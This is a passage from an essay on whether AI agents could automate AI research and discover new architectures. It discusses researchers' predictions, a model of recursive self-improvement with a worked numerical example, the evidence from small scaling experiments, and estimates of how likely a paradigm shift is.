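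A language model that writes its own code doesn't have this restriction, but it might still lack judgement about what is worth trying. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes predictions that twelve of its co-authors made, before running their experiments, about how well AI agents would do. Five put the chance of meeting the highest standard, a paper that would satisfy the original researchers as reviewers, at 20% to 30%, and two put it at 10% or less. Seven expected any shortfall to come from a lack of creativity and judgement, and one expected it to come from poor execution. These were guesses by a very small group about the systems of June 2026, but they show where people in the field then saw the weakness.

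A stronger version of this worry is that current systems may be unable to invent the architectures that would overcome their limits. AI has produced new mathematics, which counts against the idea that it can't produce anything original. But a famous conjecture states clearly what has to be proved or disproved, whereas nobody in 2016 had posed the problem "remove the recurrence and keep the attention".

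Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a model of how far automated research could go without a new paradigm. Suppose a small gain in AI capability makes research more productive by a factor that depends on *a*, and that a share *χ* of this benefit survives testing and training to reach the next system. Meanwhile progress gets harder at a rate *σ*. The ratio

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

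determines whether gains feed on themselves. Above 1, each improvement leads to a bigger one later, and below 1 the effect dies away. In Burtsev's reference case *σ* = 2 / (*X* − *x*), where *x* is the present capability and *X* the limit of what the current paradigm can achieve.

For an example with invented numbers, let *χa* be 3 and *X* be 1. At the start, with *x* = 0, *σ* is 2 and *R* is 1.5, so research accelerates itself. A third of the way to the limit, *R* has fallen to 1, and halfway it is 0.75. If a new architecture then doubled the limit to 2, *σ* would drop to 1.33 and *R* would rise to 2.25. Automated research could thus speed up, fade within one paradigm, and accelerate again after a shift. Burtsev presents such scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts, and nobody has measured *a* or *σ* well enough to say where we are. The model also takes the new architecture as given,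 so it leaves open whether AI research would produce one.

AI agents might help find a new paradigm, because small experiments can be enough to show that a design scales better. Gundlach and colleagues could detect the transformer's steeper scaling curve with training runs of at most about 10¹⁷ operations, which one modern AI chip completes in roughly five minutes. A thousand such chips could do hundreds of thousands of these runs a day. There have been too few people to think of unusual designs, write the code and tune each one fairly, but AI agents can increasingly do that work. Agents can also spend a week on an unfashionable idea without risking a career. Human researchers who change direction lose output while they retrain, according to Bao and colleagues, and grant panels tend to mark down novel proposals.

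But small runs can mislead, as they did with Kaplan's scaling rule, so the promising designs would still need large and expensive tests. Experiments on methods that learn from robots or from months of use take time, no matter how quickly an agent thinks. Forecasts of automated programming don't establish how quickly this research could go. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, predicts when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. A company could reach that point and still lack enough computing power for its experiments.

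The effect on the earlier estimates depends on which of these limits matters most. At a rate of one shift every 14 years, the chance of a shift within five years is 30%. If automation tripled the rate, the chance would rise to 66%. But if half the time between shifts is spent waiting for experiments, even agents that did everything else instantly could only double the rate, raising the chance to 51%.
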